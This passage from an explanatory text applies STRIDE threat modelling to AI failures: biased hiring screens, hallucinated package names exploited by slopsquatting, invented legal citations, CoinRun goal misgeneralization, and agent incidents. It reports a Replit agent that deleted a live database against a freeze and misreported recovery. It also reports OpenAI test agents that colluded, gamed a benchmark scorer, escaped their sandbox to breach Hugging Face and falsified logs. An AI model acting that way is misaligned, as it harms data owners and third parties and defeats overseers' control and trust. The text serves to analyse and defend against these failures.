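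No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools disadvantaged anyone. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes that could include millions of applicants. An order of October 7 confirmed that more than 15,000 people had joined the age collective, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). On November 10 Workday opposed certification and asked Lin to break up the collective. Workday says that its tools look only at qualifications, and that each customer sets up the software differently and makes its own decisions. The hearing is set for March 9, 2027, according to *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), an account of the filings on the blog Bot Mutiny.

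According to the blog, Workday also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data contained no ages, which would leave the age claim without a measured disparity. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is right, it weakens the claim about causation only slightly, because most applications fail anyway and a useful comparison would need pass rates.

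### Applying the two questions

A security review of such a screen could find nothing wrong. Suppose every applicant logs in with her own account, her résumé arrives unaltered, only the right recruiters see it, the server stays up, and a log records each decision. The company chose the model and authorized it to score applicants. No one did anything unauthorized and all six properties held, as with Fabrikam's forecast. If the managers' past choices were prejudiced, the file that records them still has integrity, because it records them accurately.

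Fabrikam lost money, which gave it a reason to investigate. A company with a biased screen may see no loss, because the people harmed are applicants it never meets. It may also be breaking the law without intending to discriminate. Breaking the law would not change either answer, even if nobody can authorize an illegal act, because authorization in STRIDE concerns access, not legality. Stricter access rules would not have helped more qualified women pass the screen.

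The proxy claim comes closest to fitting a STRIDE category. If a tool inferred an illness from a gap in employment and showed that guess to a recruiter, a team could reasonably log it as information disclosure. If the tool only lowers the score, the recruiter learns nothing about the applicant's health, but the applicant is still harmed. To catch this kind of bias, a team needs another prompt, such as the bias entry in PHANTOM-B, or an impact assessment that starts with the applicants. Shostack has complained that even Microsoft's 2019 catalogue of machine learning failures neglects bias.

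### When someone plants the bias

STRIDE does cover bias that an adversary introduces. Suppose a contractor uses a colleague's password to change 2,000 training records of graduates of women's colleges from "interviewed" to "rejected". The model then marks down such graduates, as a model trained on prejudiced choices might. This is tampering, like the poisoned sepsis records, and the company can detect and repair it in the same way. If managers had rejected those graduates themselves, the records would match their signed copy and the company would have no better labels to restore.

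Discrimination can be deliberate and still fall outside STRIDE. At the 2024 hearing, Lin asked about a vendor that builds a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, without telling the employers who buy it. The vendor is an adversary to those employers, and hiding the rule is tampering with the product they agreed to run. In her order, Lin described a hypothetical employer that sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and removes everyone over forty. This is also deliberate, but the employer is using its own system as it intends, on data it may read, so no security property fails and STRIDE has no category for it.

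## Hallucination: software packages that do not exist

A coding model may write a program that loads a package, a bundle of ready-made code, that nobody has published. This is a hallucination, a fluent model output that is false or refers to something that does not exist. Like the biased hiring screen, it violates no security property. But it can become a security failure without any change to the model, because a stranger can publish a package under the invented name.

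### Why training produces false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to assign probabilities to text by processing a very large collection of it. They prove that even if the collection contains no errors, the model will still produce some.

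The proof compares writing true statements with recognizing them. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and split them into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. Then build a test in which half the items are valid statements from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as the judge in this test. It counts as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err_test is the share of test items it misjudges, and err is the share of its own output that is false, then

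err ≥ 2 · err_test − |V|/|E| − δ

Here δ measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real frequencies, and ordinary pretraining pushes it towards zero. The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many ways to be wrong. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong dates and two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. If δ is close to zero, a model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements in the test will therefore state false birthdays at least 19% of the time.

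Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can know one only if the training text contained it. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a simpler bound. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Einstein's birthday appears many times, and large models seldom get it wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once to estimate how much a sample had missed.

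These bounds apply to models that have only been pretrained. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable, since a program that answered a fixed set of questions, used a calculator for arithmetic, and said "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate. Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but they think it often fails to because of how developers test models.

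### Grading that rewards a guess

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Training a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

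Kalai and colleagues propose subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, and stating the confidence threshold t in the question. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

if it answers. This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so a guess pays only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold. The table gives the expected score for answering, and "I don't know" always scores 0.

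| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | +0.60 | +0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | +0.95 | +0.90 | +0.80 | +0.50 |

(Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but their formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues argue that current grading rewards guessing, but they did not train a model under the new rule to see whether it hallucinated less. They also point out that a search tool does not remove this incentive, because guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing useful.

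### How often coding models invent packages

Most modern programs rely on packages that other people have published in public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, and a developer can install a package from either with a single command.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., 2024) tested 16 coding models, which generated 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. About half of the prompts came from Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from install commands in the generated code, and also asked each model which packages its code or the original task required. They then compared the names with lists of all packages in PyPI and npm, the languages' main registries, as of January 2024.

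The 16 models generated 2.23 million package names, of which 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. Without repeats, there were 205,474 nonexistent names. The average rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the 13 others, which anyone can download. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In Python, all 16 models invented more packages when the prompt concerned a topic or package popular in the previous year, as one would expect from distribution shift.

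To find out whether the errors were random, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had produced an invented name, ten times each. The same name reappeared in all ten reruns for 43% of the prompts and in none for 39%. DeepSeek-V3's guesses at Kalai's birthday were all different, perhaps because no wrong date is much more natural than another. Package names follow conventions, so one wrong name can be the model's most probable answer every time.

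The newest measurement, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026), ran the prompts from the 2024 study on five models from four companies in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. Commercial models had roughly the same rates in 2024, so coding models have improved little on this error. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model tested, is now level with the others at 4.80%.

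The comparison with 2024 is rough, because Churilov took names only from install commands and import lines and did not ask the models to list packages. His results also depend heavily on how he checked the names. An earlier version of his paper gave rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, partly because it counted correct import lines as hallucinations when the module's name differed from the package's. When he checked the names against the live registries in November 2026, every model's rate fell by about a fifth. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the models may have been trained on them, which would make the measured rates lower than the rates on new questions.

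Other models can do much worse. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, including very small ones, invented an average of 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Retrieval, which gives a model relevant documents before it answers, cut this to 11.5%. Three methods that changed how the models chose their next words raised the rate.

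### When someone publishes the invented name

If nobody has published the package, the installation fails and the developer loses a few minutes. If someone later publishes malicious code under that name, the next developer who follows the same answer from the model installs it. Seth Larson suggested the name "slopsquatting" for this attack in April 2025, according to *slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (Nesbitt, 2025). Bar Lanyado of Lasso Security had documented the attack in 2023.

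| Under the invented name, the registry has | What happens to the developer | Property violated | STRIDE category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The installation fails | None | None |
| An empty package that a researcher reserved | The package installs but the program does not work | None | None |
| Malicious code | An attacker's code runs on the developer's computer | Authenticity, then integrity | Spoofing, then tampering |

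The third row counts as spoofing because the developer mistakes a stranger's package for the ordinary library that the model seemed to recommend. Tampering follows when the package adds code to the project that the team never meant to accept. A strict reader could object to "spoofing" because there is no real package to imitate and the registry correctly recorded who published this one. Hernan and colleagues advise against fussing over labels, which is useful here because the team has to deal with malicious code under either heading.

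The unauthorized act takes place on the developer's computer. The attacker has broken no access rule at the registry, since anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm and neither reviews first uploads. The attacker has not touched the model either, so there is no altered training data to restore, unlike in the hospital with poisoned records.

Attackers do not seem to exploit many of these names yet. Churilov followed 2,282 invented names for about six months, and people registered 25 of them, or 1.1%. At least one of the registered packages contained malware, and npm removed it. He did not inspect the contents of 22 others, so more may be malicious. A list of names that all five models invent became public by mistake in April 2026, which allowed a test of whether publicity helps attackers. People registered the listed names no more often than the rest, but the test was small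 and could have detected only an increase to about 10% or more.

But one package could reach users of four different companies' models, because all five models invented the same 104 names. The models also suggested at least 23 names once used for malware that the registries had since removed. Lanyado once published an empty package under an invented name, and it drew more than 30,000 downloads in three months, according to the personal notes site dsebastien. Some of those downloads may have been automatic, but Spracklen and colleagues cite his experiment as evidence that people downloaded the package and built it into other software.

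### What a STRIDE review would have to ask

A team that draws a data flow diagram of its development process would probably show the registry as one outside party that sends packages across a trust boundary. Using STRIDE, the team would usually ask whether someone could pose as PyPI or alter a package on its way to them. An encrypted connection and a matching checksum would address both concerns, but the attacker's package would pass the same checks because it really does come from PyPI and arrives unaltered.

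To find the problem in advance, the team has to add detail to its diagram. A registry distributes packages from many publishers, so the team should ask the spoofing question about each publisher. The diagram should also show the coding model outside the trust boundary, with an arrow for the package names it supplies. For that arrow, the team should ask, "If this name is wrong, who could control what it points to?" The same question works for web addresses, phone numbers and account numbers in a model's output.

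This threat fits STRIDE's categories, but none of the six prompts a team to consider that the model might be wrong when nobody has interfered with it. Shostack's PHANTOM-B does, with entries on hallucination and over-reliance, as does the "Misinformation" entry in a risk list from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security. A team that already worries about typosquatting, in which attackers publish packages under misspelled names, is also close to finding the threat. Of the 104 names that all five of Churilov's models invented, 54 are one character away from the name of a real package.

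Checking that a package exists before installing it catches an invented name only until an attacker publishes a package under that name. In *Names Can Hurt* (2026), half of the names that small local models hallucinated were already on PyPI, as low-quality packages or lookalikes. A safer rule is to install only from an approved list, and to have a person check a new package's publisher and history before adding it. This slows developers down, and a team that lets an agent install packages has to enforce the list in software because no developer will be reading each command.

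### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A false answer can also do harm that no attacker could exploit in this way. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to the reply, passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled this out. Moffatt bought two full-price flights, applied for the refund within a week, and did not get it. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

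In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, meaning that it owed the customer a duty of care and carelessly gave false information, and the customer lost money by reasonably relying on it. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was part of the airline's own website. He also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

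The chatbot's reply may not have been a hallucination in the strict sense, because Air Canada never explained how the chatbot worked and a fixed script could have produced it. The legal result would have been the same, since Rivers held that it made no difference whether the information came from a chatbot or a static page.

Moffatt was allowed to question Air Canada's chatbot, the chatbot was authorized to answer, and all six security properties held. The chatbot's error also left nothing for an attacker to take over, because only Air Canada can set its refund policy. If the chatbot had invented a phone number for refunds, a fraudster could have acquired the number and asked callers for their card details, much as an attacker registers a package name that a model has invented. To catch the actual error, the airline needed to check the chatbot's answers against its own policy.

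### Invented court citations

Models also invent court rulings, complete with party names and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a document that cited at least six rulings that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the rulings, the lawyers stood by them and submitted supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel found that they had acted in bad faith, fined them and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a false opinion. The original error fits no STRIDE category, but knowingly presenting a fake opinion as the work of a real judge could reasonably count as spoofing.

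Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material that AI had invented, usually false citations. It leaves out mere allegations. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. That is an increase of about five a day, though some may be older cases that Charlotin learned of only later. The database depends partly on readers' reports, according to *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), and it cannot include citations that nobody checked.

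Looking up a ruling is a much better defence than looking up a package, because an outsider cannot simply add a ruling to the official record. Lawyers still need to look up rulings when they use specialist research software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

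## Goal misgeneralization: the agent that ignored the coin

In goal misgeneralization, a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one its training rewarded. This is harder to catch than an invented court ruling, which a lawyer can look up, because the model behaved correctly on every example its developers saw. The best-known case is a video game character that runs past the coin it should collect.

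### The CoinRun experiment

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past lava and monsters to reach a coin. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from a numerical reward. The agent received a reward only for reaching the coin. It trained for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, so it could not succeed by memorizing one route. The coin was at the far right of every training level.

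The researchers then put the coin in a random, reachable place and changed nothing else. The agent still dodged the monsters and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. They called this an objective robustness failure. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 version by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, adopted the current name, which another researcher, Rohin Shah, had proposed.

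*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and counted how often the agent got the coin. The trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, barely better than a program that moved or jumped right at random. The random program got it in 55.50%, because a character heading right bumps into many coins. The researchers attribute the 3.63-point difference to the agent's skill at avoiding lava and monsters. Some of them worked for Aligned AI, a company that was presenting its own method as the solution, but a test in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) supports their reading. The agent in that test earned almost the same reward after the coin was made invisible.

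Varying the coin's position a little during training mostly prevents the failure. Koch and colleagues trained more agents with the coin in a random place in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the levels. The agents ignored the coin less often as that percentage rose, and 2% was enough to cut the failure by about two-thirds. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and their agent then found coins anywhere in a level.

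The agent has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward. On 950 images from the game, the critic gave high values near the end of the level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then let the character pass through the end wall. It reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right, although the critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although the reward was for the coin.

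### Lost skill, reward hacking and the wrong goal

Shah and colleagues at DeepMind define goal misgeneralization as occurring when a model in a new setting is capable of pursuing the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. They provisionally count a model as capable of a task if developers could quickly tune it to do the task well.

Their main example is an agent that has to visit colored spheres in an order that changes each time. During training, a partner bot often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers swapped in a bot that used a wrong order, the agent followed that bot too. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it received. The researchers had deliberately produced the failure in most of their examples, but not in this one.

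When they instead turned its view upside down, the agent got stuck near the top of the map. It had lost its skill under distribution shift, so there was no longer any goal to attribute to it. Langosco and colleagues caused the same kind of failure in CoinRun by changing the image's contrast.

Reward hacking has a different cause, which is a reward for something the designers did not want. Shah and colleagues cannot settle whether one case is reward hacking or goal misgeneralization. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on people's ratings, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store. If the raters had seen few harmful questions, the model could have learned "give an informative answer" from correct ratings, which would be goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness above harmlessness, so they may have rewarded answers like this one,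 in which case the ratings were at fault. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were inconsistent.

Neither the answer alone nor a video of a CoinRun agent running past a coin shows the cause. The table compares the causes using CoinRun, with an invented case for reward hacking.

| | Lost skill | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens | The image contrast changes and the agent plays badly | The designers pay for distance covered, and the agent runs past the coin | The designers pay for the coin, and the agent runs past it |
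| Is the reward right? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Score on that reward | Low | High | Low |
| Repair | Train on more varied images | Pay for the coin | Train on levels where the coin is elsewhere |

Moving the coin during training would not fix the reward hacking case, because the agent would still earn more by running past it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can have both problems if the designers specify the goal imperfectly and the model then generalizes it badly.

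### Language models

Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. They showed it ten examples in which it had to ask a user for the values of two unknowns before calculating an expression such as x + y − 3. It handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when they asked for 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" The examples were equally consistent with asking only for needed values and with always asking a question first.

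*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a newer experiment that is closer to CoinRun. The correct answer to every multiple-choice question in the biased training set was A, and the model learned to choose answers by position instead of content. The effect also appeared on data outside the training set. This is goal misgeneralization, despite the words "reward hacking" in the title, because the marking was correct for every training question. Like CoinRun, the experiment shows that the failure can occur, but it was built to produce the failure, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

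Other unwanted behaviour in language models fits the definition less well. After fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples, such as harmful advice, some models misbehave on unrelated subjects. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) groups this with goal misgeneralization as a form of unintended generalization. But the examples were themselves bad, so it is hard to say that the model learned the wrong goal from correct feedback. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in agents that got their goal from written instructions. The longer the agents had spent on an intermediate task, the further their stated goals moved from those instructions. This drift happens within a single run, while the CoinRun agent already had the wrong goal when its training ended.

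### Whether a model has a goal

Some researchers object to attributing goals to language models at all. Observers can safely assume that animals want to feed or flee, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that nobody knows what drives a language model has, if any, so many different combinations of goals and beliefs could explain its behaviour.

One reply is that a goal need not involve a mind. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that saying a system has goals is less controversial than saying it has beliefs, because people don't usually take goals in this sense to require a mind. Koch and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) all use the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". On this view, a system has a goal if describing it that way helps predict its behaviour.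 Koch and colleagues rule out the empty description that the agent's goal is to do whatever it does.

By this standard, the word "goal" is justified in CoinRun. "Go right" predicts what the agent does when the coin moves, when the coin is invisible, and when the wall lets the character through. "Go to the wall" predicts only the first two. But the actor and critic disagree, so the agent may not have a single goal.

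The 2022 version also tries to calculate whether behaviour is goal-directed, by comparing how well a goal and a set of fixed reactions each explain a path through a small grid. Paths to the target's old location scored 0.9999 for goal-directedness, the same as paths to the correct target. Paths that wandered at random from an unfamiliar start scored 0.07. The researchers generated the paths by rule to represent each case, and they concede that the calculation soon becomes infeasible in large environments.

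The word "goal" adds less for image classifiers. Shah and colleagues describe a skin cancer model that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. They suggest that its goal became detecting rulers, but "shortcut" describes the failure just as well.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) breaks the idea of AI "scheming" into separate claims, including that a system has goals people did not intend, pursues them on its own, and hides them because it knows they are unwanted. The CoinRun result supports only the first of these and, within a game, the second. Nothing suggests that the agent knew the coin mattered and hid its indifference to it.

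### What a STRIDE review would find

Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before Covid-19, when she always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic she prefers video calls, but the assistant keeps booking tables. A data flow diagram would show Alice, the assistant, her calendar and the restaurant's booking site. All six security properties hold. Alice logs in properly, nobody alters the calendar, the restaurant receives only what it needs, and the assistant has permission to book.

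The defect is in the circle marked "assistant". None of STRIDE's six questions for that circle is about what goal the assistant learned. Extending the diagram to cover training would not reveal the defect, because the records of Alice's past dinners are true and the model file matches its checksum. A reviewer who checked every training example would find that the assistant did what Alice wanted in each one.

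Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, show mathematically how little trace the wrong goal can leave. Their example is a mouse searching mazes for cheese that usually lies in the top left corner, so "go to the corner" works nearly as well as "go to the cheese". Let α be the share of training mazes in which following the wrong goal can cost the mouse more than an amount C, and β the share of such mazes in use. In all other mazes, the best way to reach the corner is also the best way to reach the cheese. If the score for each maze lies between 0 and 1, a mouse that always heads for the corner falls short of the best possible score by

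at most α in training, but possibly by more than β · C in use.

With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, the loss is at most 0.01 in training but can exceed 0.45 in use. Training never reaches the best score exactly, so it may stop at a policy with the wrong goal. In the original CoinRun training, α was 0, and the reward did nothing to discourage going right. The proof shows only that training can produce the wrong goal. In practice, moving the coin in 2% of levels was often enough to teach the intended goal.

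STRIDE can help when the wrong goal depends on an outside party. In the sphere game, a team would draw the partner bot outside the trust boundary, ask whether someone could pose as it, and might then discover that the agent follows any bot. STRIDE also covers some consequences of wrong goals. If Alice's assistant booked a table after she had told it not to, a team could log the unauthorized action as elevation of privilege.

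### Tests that separate the goals

A team can detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal by testing it in a case where that goal and the intended one call for different behaviour. Examples include moving the coin, giving Gopher a sum with no unknowns, and shuffling the answers to a multiple-choice test. Testing on new levels of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the agent would pass. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes success at a task as an increasingly weak signal of alignment as systems become more capable.

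It is hard to know what to vary, because training always holds many things fixed. Few developers before 2020 would have thought to test a scheduling assistant on a pandemic. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate part of the search by adding a second program that looks for levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, this program moves the cheese away from the corner. In their experiments, this training produced the wrong goal less often than ordinary training, though it did not always prevent it. It requires a simulator that can create the revealing cases and a reward that is still correct in them.

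Developers can also inspect the model's internals, as Koch and colleagues did with the critic. That probe worked because they already suspected that the wall mattered and could compare images with and without the coin. Their attribution maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect an output, were less conclusive. The maps marked the end wall at least as strongly as the coin, but they didn't rule out that the coin had some effect.

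Inspection can also be falsely reassuring. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) used similar maps to examine an agent that played the table tennis game Pong. The agent easily beat its opponent, and the maps showed that it attended to the ball and both paddles, as a good player would. But when the researchers hid the opponent's paddle, the agent could no longer return the ball. The heights of that paddle and the ball were 99.6% correlated in ordinary play, so the agent had probably relied on the paddle to locate the ball. This failure is closer to lost skill than to a wrong goal, but it appeared only when the game changed.

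Another safeguard is to let the agent ask for help when it is unsure, which *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) tests on CoinRun. Each request is penalized, so the agent cannot ask at every step. The method also depends on the agent's measured uncertainty rising when the coin is moved, but an agent that has learned to go right may be just as sure of its next move.

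## Agents that did damage with no attacker behind them

A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin only loses points, but an agent that can run commands on real computers can destroy data or break into another company's systems. In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database, using access it legitimately had. In July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told the agents to do either. STRIDE's categories cover most of the damage, but not the reason the agents caused it.

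### The database that Replit's agent deleted

Jason Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business. In July 2025 he was building an app for it by "vibe coding", which means describing the software in ordinary language and letting an agent write it. According to SaaStr, nine days in, the agent deleted the app's entire live database. It contained records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

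Lemkin had ordered a freeze, a period when nothing in the software may change. SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, and Tom's Hardware quotes one order as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". When Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, it answered yes. According to Gizmodo, it also wrote that it had "panicked" when it found what looked like an empty database. That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model asked to explain itself will usually give a plausible answer whether or not it is true.

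The agent then told Lemkin that he could not recover the data, but he recovered it himself and accused the agent of lying. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's backup documentation, so the false answer may have been an ordinary hallucination.

Replit used a single database for both testing and the live app, so an agent doing development work could change live records. SaaStr admits this had never occurred to it. It also says Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The freeze therefore existed only as messages that the agent could ignore.

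### Damage without a crossed boundary

Lemkin had forbidden the agent to delete the records, so the deletion was unauthorized and violated integrity. It also violated availability, because the app could not use the records until Lemkin restored them. A team could therefore log the incident as tampering and denial of service.

Elevation of privilege fits less well. The agent gained no new rights, and it crossed no trust boundary, because the test and live data were in the same place. A team that treats an instruction as an access rule could use that label, as with Alice's assistant when it books a table against her wishes, but Replit's software had no such rule. The Replit agent is closer to the administrator in the 1999 memo who browses untrusted web sites against procedure, except that the agent's misuse did damage.

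Reviewers using STRIDE could have found the danger by asking who could change the live records, because the agent could. They would probably have missed it if they had asked only how an attacker could change them. Their diagram might also have been wrong, because SaaStr would probably have drawn two databases when there was only one.

### What OpenAI's agents did

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the tests in an environment that was meant to have no internet access, and it turned off some of its usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, so some were probably impossible.

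The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to work at OpenAI for six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. The impossible tasks seem to have started much of this. They made up 22% of the benchmark but, by OpenAI's count, 93% of the tasks the agents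 discussed with each other.

Between July 11 and July 13 the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They gained administrator rights over a group of servers, took internal credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into a customer's workspace at Modal, a cloud computing company, and used an account belonging to a user of another service. OpenAI says its own customers' data was not affected. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

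OpenAI could have stopped the tests earlier. Its agents had been leaving each other messages since May, and on June 27 a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call decided not to stop the run. On July 4 the agents overloaded an internal service that supplies software packages, and it went down. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

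On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government sites.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to cheat on the benchmark, but they disagree about what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked.

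Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it, yet they then spent days looking for a way to fool the scorer. METR's explanation accounts for this better. The agents' instructions said that only the intended method would count, and a published paper on ExploitGym led them to expect that the scorer would read through their work to check. OpenAI had never turned on such a check, so METR believes the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers.

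METR had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, which is good evidence of motive. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so METR relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. METR found that the model made many mistakes, and could not rule out that it had misled the researchers, since it had taken part in the attack.

METR found that the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical, and joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat. The transcripts contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which wrote in July that the AI "didn’t know it was hacking". Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things". He may be right that the agents had no wish to do harm.

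### Six categories and no outside attacker

Each of the six STRIDE categories matches something that OpenAI's agents did in June and July 2026.

| STRIDE category | What the agents did | Whose system |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Logged in with credentials that belonged to Hugging Face users | Hugging Face |
| Tampering | Changed a private code repository, though the change never reached the live product | Hugging Face |
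| Repudiation | Falsified some of the records of their own actions | OpenAI |
| Information disclosure | Copied private code and data | Hugging Face |
| Denial of service | Overloaded the package service | OpenAI |
| Elevation of privilege | Gained administrator rights | Both |

The repudiation entry is the least certain. METR found falsified records in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them small and obvious tests. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The agents' attempts were aimed at the automatic scorer, and neither investigation found much evidence of attempts to fool people.

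The denial of service seems to have been an accident, because the agents were using the package service to communicate and taking it down did not help them. This is like the misconfigured process in the 1999 memo that uses up all the processor's time.

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary attack. Its data flow diagram would show OpenAI's agents as outside parties, and defences such as cancelling stolen credentials work whether a person or a program stole them. For OpenAI, the attacker was one of its own processes, which a STRIDE review would normally treat as something to protect. Reviewers would ask how an outsider could tamper with an agent or pose as one, but they would be less likely to ask what the agent itself could do to the package service or to a company missing from the diagram.

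### Treating the agent as an untrusted insider

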